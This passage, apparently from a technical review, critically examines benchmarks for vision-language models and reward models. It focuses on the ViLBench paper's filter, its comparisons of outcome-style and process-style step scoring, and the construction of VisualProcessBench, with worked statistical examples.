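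Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, filtered MMMU in a similar way and then made guessing harder. Four text-only models tried each question ten times, and the researchers removed questions that at least three models usually got right. Human experts, with help from other models, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. In another version, the model sees only a photograph or screenshot containing the question, the options and the image.

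| Version | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| Filtered, about four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| Filtered, up to ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
| Question inside the picture | 49.7% | 12.4% |

The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.7 points. The guessing formula from earlier gives an idea of how much of that came from losing lucky guesses. If GPT-4o worked out the answer to a share s of the questions and guessed at random on the rest, its score with about four options implies that

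s = (0.647 − 0.249)/(1 − 0.249) = 0.53

With up to ten options, the same s gives an expected accuracy of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128, or about 59%. Random guessing therefore accounts for a little over half of the drop. GPT-4o may have lost the other 5 points because it could no longer reach the answer by ruling out weak options, or because some of the new options were plausible.

Written reasoning affects scores on MMMU-Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% on the ten-option version when it answered directly and 55.0% when prompted to reason step by step. The benefit varied by subject, with GPT-4o gaining 14.5 points in technology and engineering but only 1.6 in art and design. Writing out steps can therefore help a model find the answer, but the gains don't measure how many of those steps were correct.

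Making the image necessary doesn't fix that. Suppose the baker's problem showed the 8 bags of 6 rolls in a photograph instead of giving those numbers in the text. Without the photograph, a model couldn't work out the answer, and with ten options it would rarely guess 7. But a model that was given the photograph and wrote solution B would still get full marks.

### Suites that looked past the answer

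A few earlier suites did test more than the final answer. GQA (Hudson and Manning, 2019) includes a consistency score, which measures how often a model that answers one question correctly also answers related questions correctly when their answers follow from the first. For example, a model that says the apple on the plate is red should say "yes" when asked whether there is a red apple on the plate. Contradictions between such answers expose some lucky guesses, but the score only compares short answers, so it can't locate a mistake in the reasoning behind them.

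Visual Commonsense Reasoning, by Zellers and colleagues, directly tests whether a model can recognise a good reason among poor ones. The model sees a still from a film and chooses one of four answers to a question about it. It then chooses one of four rationales for the correct answer. On the combined task it gets credit only if both choices are right, which happens 1 time in 16 with random guessing. A model could pass without having used the rationale to choose its answer, and it never has to write its own reasoning.

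MathVerse, a suite of mathematics problems with diagrams, presents each problem in several versions. Text-dominant versions repeat in words much of what the diagram shows, while vision-dominant versions give that information only in the diagram. Comparing the versions shows how much a model relies on the text. MathVerse also uses GPT-4 to identify and score the key steps in each solution, but the experiment on reward models below does not use those scores, only the answers.

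### Seven judges and five suites

Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VILBENCH*, used VQA suites to test how well vision-language models work as reward models. They chose MMStar, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse, MathVista (mathematics problems with pictures) and RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes).

GPT-4o wrote up to 16 solutions to each question. Seven judge models, GPT-4o itself and six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then scored every step from 1 to 5. The prompt instructed them to rate how well the step helped to address the question, considering its relevance, coherence, accuracy and clarity. Because accuracy was only one of four criteria, a vague but true step could lose marks.

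The researchers turned these scores into two selectors and tested both with best-of-N selection. The "ORM" used the last step's score, and the "PRM" used the average across all steps. The judges had no training on outcome or step labels, so the experiment compares two aggregation rules, not two kinds of supervision.

Suppose a judge gives 5 to each step of solution A and gives 2, 2, 5 and 5 to the steps of solution B. The PRM averages the step scores, so A gets 5 and B gets 3.5, but the ORM uses only the last step's score, so both get 5. Such ties arise easily if the judge uses whole numbers from 1 to 5, because the last step can then have only five different scores, and among 16 solutions at least four must share one. An average over five steps can take 21 different values. Averaging may therefore choose better simply because it breaks ties, even if the earlier scores contain only a little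 information about whether the answer is right.

### Small and inconsistent margins

The ORM was more accurate than the PRM by an average of 0.3 points on MMStar, MMMU-Pro, MathVerse and MathVista, while the PRM led by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA. These averages support Tu and colleagues' conclusion that neither is best on every task, but that conclusion gives little indication of the size of the difference. Weighting the five suites equally puts the PRM ahead by 0.1 points. Weighting them by number of questions puts the ORM ahead by less than 0.1 points, assuming it led by 0.3 points on each of the first four suites.

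Chance could explain both of the reported margins. RealWorldQA has 756 questions, so the PRM's lead of 1.7 points is about 13 questions. If 13% of the questions were discordant, as in the earlier worked example, the standard error for one judge would be about 1.3 points, and the PRM's lead would be well short of two standard errors. For the other four suites together, with 5,092 questions, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, larger than the ORM's lead.

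Averaging over seven judges removes some of the noise in their scores. But all seven chose from the same GPT-4o solutions to the same questions, so they aren't seven independent experiments. The number of discordant questions for each judge would be more informative than results from more judges.

RealWorldQA, where the PRM had its biggest lead over the ORM, is also the suite where selecting solutions with reward models worked worst. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, where the model writes a single solution by always choosing the most likely next token. Even with 16 candidates to choose from, only four of the reward models beat GPT-4o's greedy solutions on RealWorldQA. On each of the other suites, most reward models beat the baseline once they had more than four candidates.

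Tu and colleagues were surprised that the ORM did slightly better on the mathematical suites, since PRMs had done better in earlier work on text. They suggest this is because vision-language models are trained heavily on understanding images and little on scoring steps. That may be right, but the results don't really conflict, because the earlier work compared reward models trained on different labels, whereas Tu and colleagues compared two ways of combining an untrained judge's scores.

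### Averaging only the last steps

Tu and colleagues also tried averaging scores over the last two, four and eight steps. Averaging over the last two worked best, with accuracy higher than the ORM's by 0.41 points on MMStar and 0.57 points on MathVista. They recommend using the last few steps as a compromise between outcome and process scoring.

Each of these gains amounts to about six questions. The researchers also compared five rules and reported the winner's lead on the same questions, which tends to exaggerate that lead. Choosing the number of steps on one suite and testing it on another would give a fairer estimate.

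Even if the gain is real, it may not come from checking the reasoning. The last two steps of a solution often contain the final calculation and the answer. In the example above, the last two lines of solution B both score 5, so averaging them leaves it tied with solution A. The false lines come earlier and don't affect the average. The rule may work because two scores for nearly the same thing are less noisy than one, and because an average of two scores has nine possible values instead of five.

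### Whether better models make better judges

Earlier research had found that stronger vision-language models tend to score whole answers better. Tu and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for scoring steps. For five of their judges, they used Pearson's r to correlate each judge's own accuracy on a suite with the accuracy of the GPT-4o solutions it selected. Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no linear relationship.

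| Suite | Scorer | r | p-value | Approximate 95% interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | PRM | 0.003 | 0.996 | −0.88 to 0.88 |
| MMStar | ORM | 0.251 | 0.683 | −0.82 to 0.93 |
| MathVista | PRM | 0.116 | 0.852 | −0.85 to 0.91 |
| MathVista | ORM | 0.311 | 0.611 | −0.79 to 0.94 |

The intervals, calculated from the reported correlations and the five judges, include almost every possible relationship. With only five points, r would have to be above 0.88 or below −0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. The data are compatible with a strong tendency for better models to be either better or worse step judges. They also provide no evidence that the relationship differs between the ORM and the PRM.

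On both suites, the accuracies of the judges' selections fell within about 3 points of each other, so different results on a few questions could change the judges' ranking. A useful test would need many more judges, and solutions on which good and bad judges make clearly different choices.

GPT-4o was the strongest model but a weak judge under both rules. Tu and colleagues suggest that it tends to score solutions too highly. Adding a point to every score wouldn't change which solution came first, so inflated scores could do harm only by giving good and bad solutions the same score, most obviously the maximum of 5. GPT-4o was also the only judge scoring its own solutions. If it had misread a diagram when writing a solution, it might have misread it the same way when scoring the steps. Repeating the test with solutions from another model would help separate these explanations.

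### Text-heavy and image-heavy questions

The clearest difference in the experiment is between types of question. On MathVerse, the researchers looked separately at text-dominant questions and visual-dominant ones.

| Type of question | Greedy decoding | Chosen by the ORM | Chosen by the PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | 58.9% | 62.2%, a gain of 3.3 points | 62.0%, a gain of 3.1 points |
| Visual-dominant | 51.0% | 49.0%, a loss of 2.0 points | 48.9%, a loss of 2.1 points |

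Selection with either the ORM or the PRM helped on text-dominant questions and hurt on visual-dominant ones. The effect of ORM selection differed by 5.3 points between the two question types. The ORM and the PRM never differed by more than 0.2 points.

Tu and colleagues describe text-dominant tasks as a strength of PRMs in their introduction, but the ORM gained slightly more on those questions. They later suggest that PRMs lose accuracy on visual questions because they give too much weight to irrelevant steps. That can't be the main reason, because the ORM uses only the last step and lost nearly the same amount.

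A more likely explanation, which the researchers also propose, is that the judges are better at criticising text than at checking it against a picture. A judge can detect that 8 × 6 isn't 46 without the image, but it must read an angle correctly itself to detect that a solution has misread it.

The greedy baseline complicates this too. Developers normally add randomness to make sampled solutions differ, and a typical sampled solution may be less accurate than a greedy one. A judge could therefore choose better than chance and still score below greedy decoding. Showing that the judges actively chose badly on visual questions would require comparing them with random choice, or with majority voting, on the same 16 solutions.

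Experiments with trained reward models give further reason to suspect that scorers rely on text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three sets of paired responses to questions or instructions about images. In each pair, one response was marked as better, and the reward model had to give it the higher score. With images, the models were right on an average of 91.4% of held-out pairs from the set they had trained on. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points. Models trained and tested without images were only 1.2 points less accurate than those trained and tested with them.

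In one of the three sets, for example, the worse responses are good ones with false details added, and those details often have little to do with the question. A reward model could learn to mark down irrelevant description without checking whether it was true. This strategy fails on responses made in other ways. The models' average accuracy fell to 68.1% on pairs from the sets they had not trained on.

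Li and colleagues then split these unfamiliar pairs by whether a text-only reward model had judged them correctly. Models given the images scored an average of 39.5 points lower on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Giving such pairs more weight during training reduced the problem, raising average accuracy on unfamiliar sets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

These reward models score whole responses, so the experiment doesn't compare outcome and process supervision. Tu's judges were also general models without this training, and may rely on text less or in different ways. But the same control would work for them. If a judge chose equally well without the images, its scores for steps that describe the picture couldn't be based on the picture.

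### VQA suites beside step-wise benchmarks

Because the ordinary suites barely separated the two selectors, Tu and colleagues picked 600 questions on which the judges' step scores had done better than their last-step scores. They still graded only the final answers, and told the grading model to "ignore any reasoning or intermediate steps". Other benchmarks label individual steps, including ProcessBench for text-based mathematics and VisualProcessBench for solutions to problems with images.

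| Benchmark | What it tests | One item | Label | Metric | What can pass undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA and its balanced version | A solver | An image and a question | Ten people's answers | Agreement with those answers | Answers based on patterns in the questions, though less often in the balanced version |
| MMStar and MMMU-Pro | A solver | An image and a question that text-only models usually fail | The right option | Final-answer accuracy | Misread images, mistakes that cancel out and lucky guesses |
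| GQA's consistency score | A solver | A correctly answered question and others that follow from it | The right answers | Share of the related questions answered correctly | Faulty reasoning behind consistent answers |
| Visual Commonsense Reasoning | A solver | A film still with four answers and four rationales | The right answer and rationale | Share of items with both right | An answer chosen for some other reason |
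| Best-of-N selection on VQA suites | A reward model or judge | A question and a pool of solutions | The right answer | Final-answer accuracy of the chosen solutions | Flawed-but-correct solutions that the scorer prefers to sound ones |
| ProcessBench | A reward model or judge | One written solution | The first wrong step, or none | F1 score | Failure to recognise errors after the first |
| VisualProcessBench | A reward model or judge | The steps of a solution about an image | Whether each step is correct | Agreement with the step labels | Scores that match the labels but make a poor training reward |

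## Selecting questions by disagreement in judge scores

Only questions that one selector gets right and the other gets wrong can separate the two, and ordinary suites contain relatively few of them. To build a benchmark with more, Tu and colleagues kept 600 questions from the five suites they had already used. On these questions, selecting answers by a judge's average step score had been right more often than selecting by its last-step score. They named the set ViLBench and describe it as requiring "intensive process reward signals".

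### How the filter works

The five suites contain 5,848 questions between them. The filter has five stages:

1. A solver writes 16 solutions to each question.
2. Six open-weight judge models score every step of every solution from 1 to 5.
3. Each judge chooses one solution by its last-step score (the "ORM") and one by its average step score (the "PRM").
4. S_orm is the share of the six judges whose ORM choice has the right answer, and S_prm is the same share for their PRM choices.
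5. The researchers rank the questions by S = S_prm − S_orm and take a set number from each suite.

Tu and colleagues call S_orm and S_prm "average scores" without defining them further. The scores may be shares of right choices, which would fit the researchers' stated aim of finding questions where the judges do well as PRMs and worse as ORMs. If so, S can take only 13 values between −1 and 1, so many questions tie, and the researchers don't explain how they broke the ties. They also don't name the solver for this stage, but it was presumably GPT-4o, which had written all the solutions in their earlier experiment.

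| Suite | Questions available | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 1,500 | 150 | 10.0% |
| MathVista | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% |
| MathVerse | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,592 | 100 | 6.3% |
| RealWorldQA | 756 | 100 | 13.2% |
| Total | 5,848 | 600 | 10.3% |

Two solutions to the baker's problem show how a single judge affects S. Solution A is correct throughout, and solution C has an error in its third line, where it divides 28 by 4 and gets 6. Suppose the judge gives A's lines 5, 5, 5 and 4, and C's lines 5, 5, 2 and 5. The averages are 4.75 and 4.25, so the PRM chooses A. The ORM uses only the last line's score, which is 4 for A and 5 for C, so it chooses C, which is wrong. This judge adds to S_prm but not to S_orm.

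Now suppose all six judges have chosen solutions to three questions.

| Question | Judges right as ORM | Judges right as PRM | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 of 6 | The same 3 of 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | −0.33 |

Question 1 ranks highest. On question 2 the judges are evenly split, but S is zero because each judge does equally well under both rules. S measures disagreement between two uses of the same judges, not between different judges. On question 3 the two uses also disagree, but in the ORM's favour, so it ranks lowest.

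### Results on the 600 questions

Tu and colleagues tested the set with four solvers. Three wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the fourth, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, wrote only four because of the cost. Three of the six filtering judges then chose among the solutions: the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table gives their average accuracy.

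| Solver | ORM | PRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.8% | 31.1% | 0.3 points |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 27.8% | 28.7% | 0.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 31.1% | 3.0 points |
| o1 | 34.9% | 34.9% | 0.0 points |

GPT-4o scored 27.3% without selection when prompted to reason step by step. The reported average gain of 1.4 points from using the judges as PRMs covers only the first three solvers. Including o1 lowers it to about 1.05 points.

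They suggest that o1 showed no gain because it hides its internal reasoning and its visible steps lack detail. The smaller pool could also be responsible, since the selector had only four candidates to choose from instead of 16. Cutting the other solvers' pools to four would test that explanation.

The pool size behind these figures is unclear. The three judges' PRM accuracy averages 31.5% over the four solvers. In another table in the same paper, the same judges average 29.8% over pools of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and no more than 31.2% at any one size. The 1.7-point difference between the two averages is larger than the average gain the paper reports, so readers need to know which pools produced the results.

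### Choosing the extremes of a noisy difference

S is noisy because a different sample of 16 solutions would change some of the judges' choices. Many of the questions with the highest S will be ones where the PRM did better by chance, so its lead on the selected questions will shrink when measured again on new samples.

Luck alone can produce a large lead. Suppose averaging step scores has no real advantage and, for each judge, corrects a wrong choice on a random 6.5% of questions and replaces a right choice with a wrong one on another 6.5%. This gives the 13% rate of discordant questions in the earlier worked example. If these changes are independent across judges, about a quarter of the questions will have a positive S. Keeping the top 600 of 5,848 gives the PRM a lead of about 24 points on the solutions used for filtering, and an expected lead of zero on new ones. Real judges choose from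 the same pools, so their changes are partly correlated, which would make the initial lead larger.

Tu and colleagues don't report the PRM's lead on the filtering data. The smallest possible positive S is 1/6, so if all 600 questions had a positive S, the lead was at least 16.7 points. In the tests it was between 0 and 3 points.

The three solvers other than GPT-4o provide the best check, because none of them had written solutions for the earlier benchmarking. Their average gain was 0.4 points, or about two questions in 600. The researchers didn't test these solvers on unselected questions, so even this small gain has no baseline. With GPT-4o's solutions, the PRM already led by 1.7 points on RealWorldQA before any filtering.

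GPT-4o's 3-point gain is harder to interpret because the researchers don't say whether they used the same GPT-4o solutions for benchmarking, filtering and testing. They could have, since the pools held 16 solutions at each stage. Complete reuse seems unlikely, though, because the judges scored deterministically. On identical pools they would have repeated their earlier choices, and the PRM's lead would probably have been close to the filter's 17 points or more. The researchers may still have reused some solutions, or the 3-point gain may be an average that includes smaller pools.

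New solutions from GPT-4o would not make the test fully independent either, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the same judges may score them the same way. The 3-point gain could therefore hold for GPT-4o with these three judges but not for other solvers or judges. The gain is also only about two standard errors from zero if 13% of the questions are discordant.

### Why the questions look so hard

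Tu and colleagues cite GPT-4o's 27.3% as evidence that ViLBench is difficult. Some of that difficulty comes from the filter. A question has a positive S only if at least one judge chose a wrong answer as an ORM, so the filter removes every question that GPT-4o always solved. More generally, S_orm can't be higher than 1 − S. Question 1 in the example has an S of 0.67, so at most a third of the judges chose correctly when judging by the last step.

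A filter based on one model's solutions can also select questions that are especially hard for that model. With ORM selection, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30.8% on ViLBench and GPT-4o scored 28.1%. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.7% for GPT-4o and 51.7% for the same small model on the ordinary MMMU suite. The ViLBench scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models are about equally good at answering questions about images. One would expect this reversal if the filter had selected questions that GPT-4o often got wrong.

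Wrong reference answers could also lower the scores, because most good solutions to those questions would count as failures and the few that match the reference would do so by accident. A judge may pick one of these matching solutions under one rule and miss it under the other, giving the question a high but uninformative S. The paper describes no manual check of the selected questions.

The automatic grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, may also introduce errors. Its prompt is to check whether the "final letter answer" matches the reference, but the answers to some questions are numbers. The grader may handle these correctly anyway, and grading a sample by hand would show whether it does.

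### Flawed reasoning can pass through the filter

A question's S does not rise when judges prefer sound solutions to flawed ones with correct answers. If a pool holds only solutions A and B from the baker's problem, each judge is right whichever it chooses, because both reach the correct answer, 7. S is therefore zero, even if every PRM chooses the sound solution and every ORM chooses the flawed one.

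If a pool holds only B and C, a PRM that checks steps carefully can fail by selecting C, whose answer is wrong, as in the earlier example. An ORM that identifies the right answer selects B. If this happens with all six judges, S is −1, and the filter ranks the question last. Questions on which checking the reasoning leads to selecting a wrong answer are therefore among the least likely to enter ViLBench.

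ViLBench has no step labels to identify solutions with flawed steps and correct final answers. Its questions were selected because a particular way of combining judge scores once found more right answers on them. That doesn't establish that they lead to more of these flawed solutions than the excluded questions do, or that a solver needs process supervision to learn them.

### ViLPRM and its training data

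The ViLBench paper also introduces ViLPRM, a PRM built from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and tests it on the benchmark. Its training data, ViLReward-73K, contains 73,560 scored steps collected by exploring alternative solutions to 16,926 questions from five datasets. About 80% of the steps come from mathematics.

The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats the partial solutions to a question as a branching tree. In each of ten rounds, the search selects a branch, adds possible next steps, continues from them to an answer and updates the scores of the steps that led there. GPT-4o checked the final answers against the reference, so each step's value, from 0 to 1, partly reflects whether the step led to a correct answer, as a Monte Carlo label does. They trained ViLPRM to predict these values by minimising the squared error.

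They compared ViLPRM with URSA, an 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on more than a million examples, mostly from mathematics. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four solvers.

| Candidates | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | URSA | ViLPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.7% | 30.7% | 29.0% | 31.0% | 31.5% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 31.2% | 30.8% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| 8 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.0% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
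| 16 | 28.8% | 29.0% | 26.7% | 30.3% | 31.3% |
| Average | 30.2% | 30.2% | 28.9% | 30.6% | 31.5% |

On average, ViLPRM leads URSA by 0.9 points and the untrained model it started from by 1.3 points. With 16 candidates, its lead over the untrained model is 2.5 points. Between 8 and 16 candidates, all three untrained judges got worse while both trained PRMs improved slightly. This is consistent with the earlier argument that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that a selector might rate highly. The changes between 4 and 8 candidates are harder to compare because the researchers sampled only four solutions from o1 and don't explain how they included o1 in the averages for larger pools.

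These results can't show that training on steps beats training on outcomes, because ViLPRM and URSA both learned from step labels. They also differ in size, base model and data. In a more relevant comparison in the paper's appendix, Tu and colleagues tested ViLPRM against InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter ORM trained to give each response a single score.

| Solver, best-of-16 | Trained ORM | ViLPRM |
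|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.17% | 33.17% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 28.17% | 30.00% |
| GPT-4o | 28.50% | 30.87% |
| o1 | 38.91% | 36.07% |
| Average | 32.19% | 32.53% |

The PRM led by 0.34 points here and by 0.39 points in best-of-8 selection. The paper describes this as a test on 200 randomly chosen ViLBench questions, where 0.34 points is less than one question per solver. But a single run on 200 questions can only give multiples of 0.5%, so figures such as 33.17% must come from repeated runs or a different number of questions. Either way, a trained ORM almost matched the PRM on questions selected because step scores had worked better. The ORM was also the larger model, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training, but it counts against the claim that the questions require step-wise rewards.

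### The parallelogram example

One example in the paper asks for the perimeter of a parallelogram, and the reference answer is 44 metres. In one solution, o1 uses a length of 12 metres as the height and gets about 47.7 metres. In the other, it uses 12 metres as the length of a side and gets 2 × (10 + 12) = 44 metres.

| Solution | URSA's step scores | URSA's average | ViLPRM's step scores | ViLPRM's average |
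|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m as height, answer 47.7 | 0.922, 0.914, 0.922, 0.805 | 0.891 | 0.793, 0.758, 0.719, 0.766 | 0.759 |
| 12 m as side, answer 44 | 0.926, 0.930, 0.297 | 0.718 | 0.785, 0.859, 0.816 | 0.820 |

URSA selects the wrong solution, while ViLPRM selects the right one. Tu and colleagues suggest that URSA favors complex reasoning over accurate reasoning because its training data contained so much mathematics.

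This example is a poor illustration of why step scores matter. Using only the last step's score would give the same two choices, as would using the minimum or the product. URSA's last-step scores are 0.805 for the wrong solution and 0.297 for the right one, while ViLPRM's are 0.766 and 0.816. URSA's mistake comes almost entirely from its low score for the final calculation in the right solution. Without the last steps, its average would be slightly higher for the right solution (0.928) than for the wrong one (0.919).

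ViLPRM doesn't clearly locate the error in the wrong solution either. The solution first uses the height in the second step, which scores 0.758, only slightly below the first step's 0.793. The third step scores lowest, at 0.719, although it correctly solves the equation from the second step.

The solution with the right answer may also be flawed. Its first step describes the 12-metre line as dashed but "actually the top/bottom side". A step label would show whether the diagram supports that description, but ViLBench supplies only the final answer, 44.

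In a medical example from the paper, URSA also scored the final step of the wrong solution (0.965) above that of the right one (0.149), so its last-step scores alone would have caused the mistake.

### The case for filtering

A filter like ViLBench's addresses the problem that best-of-N tests often separate reward models poorly, even when the models differ in their ability to judge steps. *PRMBench* (2025) reports best-of-8 accuracies between 72.7% and 75.1% for seven PRMs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. On its own measure of step-level judgement, the same models range from 47.0 to 65.5, with a standard deviation of 6.4. The two measures produce almost unrelated rankings.

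Removing questions on which two selectors always get the same result loses no information about the gap between them. In the earlier worked example, a test needed about 5,200 questions to detect a 1-point gap. If a filter removed two-thirds of the questions, and the selectors agreed on all of those, both the gap and the share of discordant questions would triple, and the test would need about 1,730 questions. In practice, nobody knows in advance which questions the selectors will agree on, so the filter has to predict them from other solutions or judges.

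This prediction needs no human labels. For 5,848 questions with 16 solutions each, six judges score 93,568 solutions, and the same step scores work for both the ORM and the PRM. People could then focus their labeling on a few hundred questions instead of several thousand.

ViLBench's filter favors one selector because it takes questions from only one end of the ranking. Ranking by the absolute value of S could still find discordant questions without favoring either selector. It would keep question 3 from the example as well as question 1. If averaging the step scores had no real advantage, the questions the PRM got right by luck would then balance those the ORM got right by luck.

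Some comparisons don't need a filter. *VRPRM* (2025) tested a PRM before and after reinforcement learning by having each version choose among eight solutions on six ordinary suites. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 8.4 to 9.5 points higher, depending on the size of the solver. Filtering is most useful when the expected difference is small, which is also when the noise in S matters most.

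### Disagreement finds hard cases, agreement finds clean labels

Zhang and colleagues, the Qwen team whose PRMs appeared earlier, selected for agreement instead. They labeled each solution twice, once using Monte Carlo completions and once using a judge model, and trained only on solutions where both methods agreed on where the error was. This consensus filter kept about 40% of the data.

Agreement between two methods is evidence that a label is correct, because methods that make unrelated mistakes will rarely make the same one. Suppose each method correctly finds the first error in an eight-step solution 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the eight wrong verdicts (the seven other steps and "no error"). They agree on the right step in 36% of cases and on the same wrong verdict in 2%. Keeping only the 38% of cases where they agree raises the share of correct labels from 60%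 to about 95%.

The discarded solutions would make a much better test of the two methods than the kept ones, which would give both methods the same score. In about three-quarters of the discarded solutions, exactly one method is right, so they show which method is better. Although agreement is useful for choosing training labels, where a wrong label does harm, test cases are better chosen by disagreement, provided that someone else supplies the right answer.

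Filtering by agreement keeps mistakes that both methods make. It also tends to discard solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps. Hard Monte Carlo labels mark no error in solution B, but a careful judge would mark its first line as wrong, so the filter removes solution B from the training data. Even so, a model that Zhang's team trained on data filtered this way found the errors in over half of such solutions in ProcessBench.

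*VL-RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for models that judge answers about images, selected pairs of responses that a group of small vision-language models consistently misjudged. These pairs were also difficult for much larger models. For reasoning questions, which had no existing preference labels, *VL-RewardBench* used commercial models to write responses and GPT-4o to assess them.

A pair that every model misjudges may be hard or mislabeled. To tell which, the builders had people verify all the preference labels. This check is the most important difference from ViLBench's procedure. The final benchmark has 1,250 examples.

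The filter still affects how to interpret the scores. Choosing at random between two responses gives 50% accuracy, yet all eight models in Tu and colleagues' comparison on VL-RewardBench scored lower, from 27.4% to 48.1%. ViLPRM scored 46.3%. Such low scores are expected when a benchmark keeps pairs that similar models get wrong, so they don't mean that these models are useless on ordinary pairs.

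| Filter | What it keeps | Protection against wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBench | Questions on which judges choose better by average score than by last score | No manual check described |
| Zhang and colleagues' consensus filter | Solutions on which two labelling methods locate the same error | Agreement between the methods |
| VL-RewardBench | Pairs of responses that small models misjudge | People verify the preference labels |

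Language researchers criticised filtered test sets well before these benchmarks appeared. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that removing questions that are easy for a current model can also remove skills the test should cover. A low score on the remaining questions then indicates that they are hard for that model, but not how well it does the task as a whole.

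In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of filtering on language test sets, using 18 different models in turn. The filtered sets were harder, but the ranking of the models being compared could change with the model used for filtering. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed. Both problems could affect ViLBench, since its questions were selected using one group of judges and no one checked whether the questions they disagreed on had clear answers.

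### A fairer test of the filter

ViLBench has had little independent use. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge assistance to visually impaired people, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) both cite it, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the filter or new scores on the 600 questions. VRPRM's developers evaluated later vision-language PRMs on ordinary benchmark suites instead, as did Ong and colleagues.

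Tu and colleagues could run a first check on their existing data. They could compute S from eight of the 16 solutions and three of the six judges, choose the top questions, and measure the PRM's lead using the other eight solutions and three judges. If the lead disappeared, most of the original selection would have been luck. If it remained, the questions would at least have a stable property for GPT-4o's solutions.

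The next check also needs different solvers, because Ong and colleagues found that the benefit of selection can depend heavily on which model generates the candidates. On PuzzleVQA, a set of abstract visual puzzles, their 3-billion-parameter PRM improved Qwen-2.5-VL-7B by 7.5 points, Gemma3-12B by 12.7 and Qwen-2.5-VL-32B by about 21. Without the PRM, the three solvers had scored within 3 points of one another.

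A scorer's benchmark result can be an equally poor guide to its usefulness on new pools. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that the benchmark accuracy of small trained scorers did not predict how much they improved best-of-N selection across captioning and question-answering tests. In one comparison, the scorer that ranked lower on the benchmark selected better by 3.6 points. A filter that worked only with its original judges and solver would be little help to developers who use different ones.

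The test also needs a control set of randomly chosen questions, with the same number from each suite as the filtered set. If the PRM leads by 3 points on both sets, for example, the filter has added nothing. Chen and colleagues took a related precaution with MMStar by testing fourteen text-only models that they had not used to choose its questions.

Comparing the lead on two sets requires more questions than measuring it on one, because both measurements contain noise. With 600 questions in each set and 13% of them discordant, the standard error of the difference between the two leads is about 2.1 points. For a 3-point difference to reach two standard errors, each set would need nearly 1,200 questions. A filter that worked would raise the share of discordant questions in the set it selects, which would increase the number required.

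To find out whether step scores lead to sounder solutions, people would also have to read the solutions each rule chose. ViLBench is small enough to make this feasible. At the accuracies reported for GPT-4o, each judge would choose about 170 right answers as an ORM and 190 as a PRM, and many would be the same solutions. Annotators would need to read each solution only once to count how many of each rule's right answers had a wrong step.

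## Vision-language benchmarks with a label on every step

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to questions about images, with every step judged by paid annotators. The benchmark tests whether a reward model or judge can tell correct steps from incorrect ones. It is meant as an alternative to best-of-N selection, in which most of the computation goes to running the solver and the results depend on which solver wrote the candidates.

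### Building VisualProcessBench

The questions come from five existing suites: MathVerse (1,026), MathVision (712), DynaMath (570), WeMath (291) and MMMU (267). All but MMMU are collections of mathematics problems. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QvQ-72B-Preview each generated between 825 and 870 of the solutions, and InternVL2.5-78B generated the other 306.

Thirteen people with at least a university degree did the labelling in three days. They saw the image, the question, the reference answer and the solution, and could skip questions they didn't understand. They labelled a step "neutral" if it involved no reasoning or added no information, such as an opening statement of the plan to analyse the options.

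| Label | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16,585 | 61.5% |
| Incorrect | 7,691 | 28.5% |
| Neutral | 2,674 | 9.9% |
| Total | 26,950 | |

At about $37 per person per day, the labels cost roughly $1,440, or five cents a step. Each person judged about 690 steps a day, which leaves around 40 seconds per step in an eight-hour day. In ProcessBench, at least three mathematicians read each solution. Wang and colleagues instead reviewed about 10% of each batch of 300 solutions and sent back any batch in which they found errors. If 2% of the solutions in a batch were mislabelled, a reviewer checking 30 would miss all the mislabelled ones more than half the time.

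ProcessBench requires models to find only the first wrong step in a solution, whereas VisualProcessBench requires them to find every wrong step. VisualProcessBench made this change because newer models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so the first error may not indicate whether later steps are wrong.

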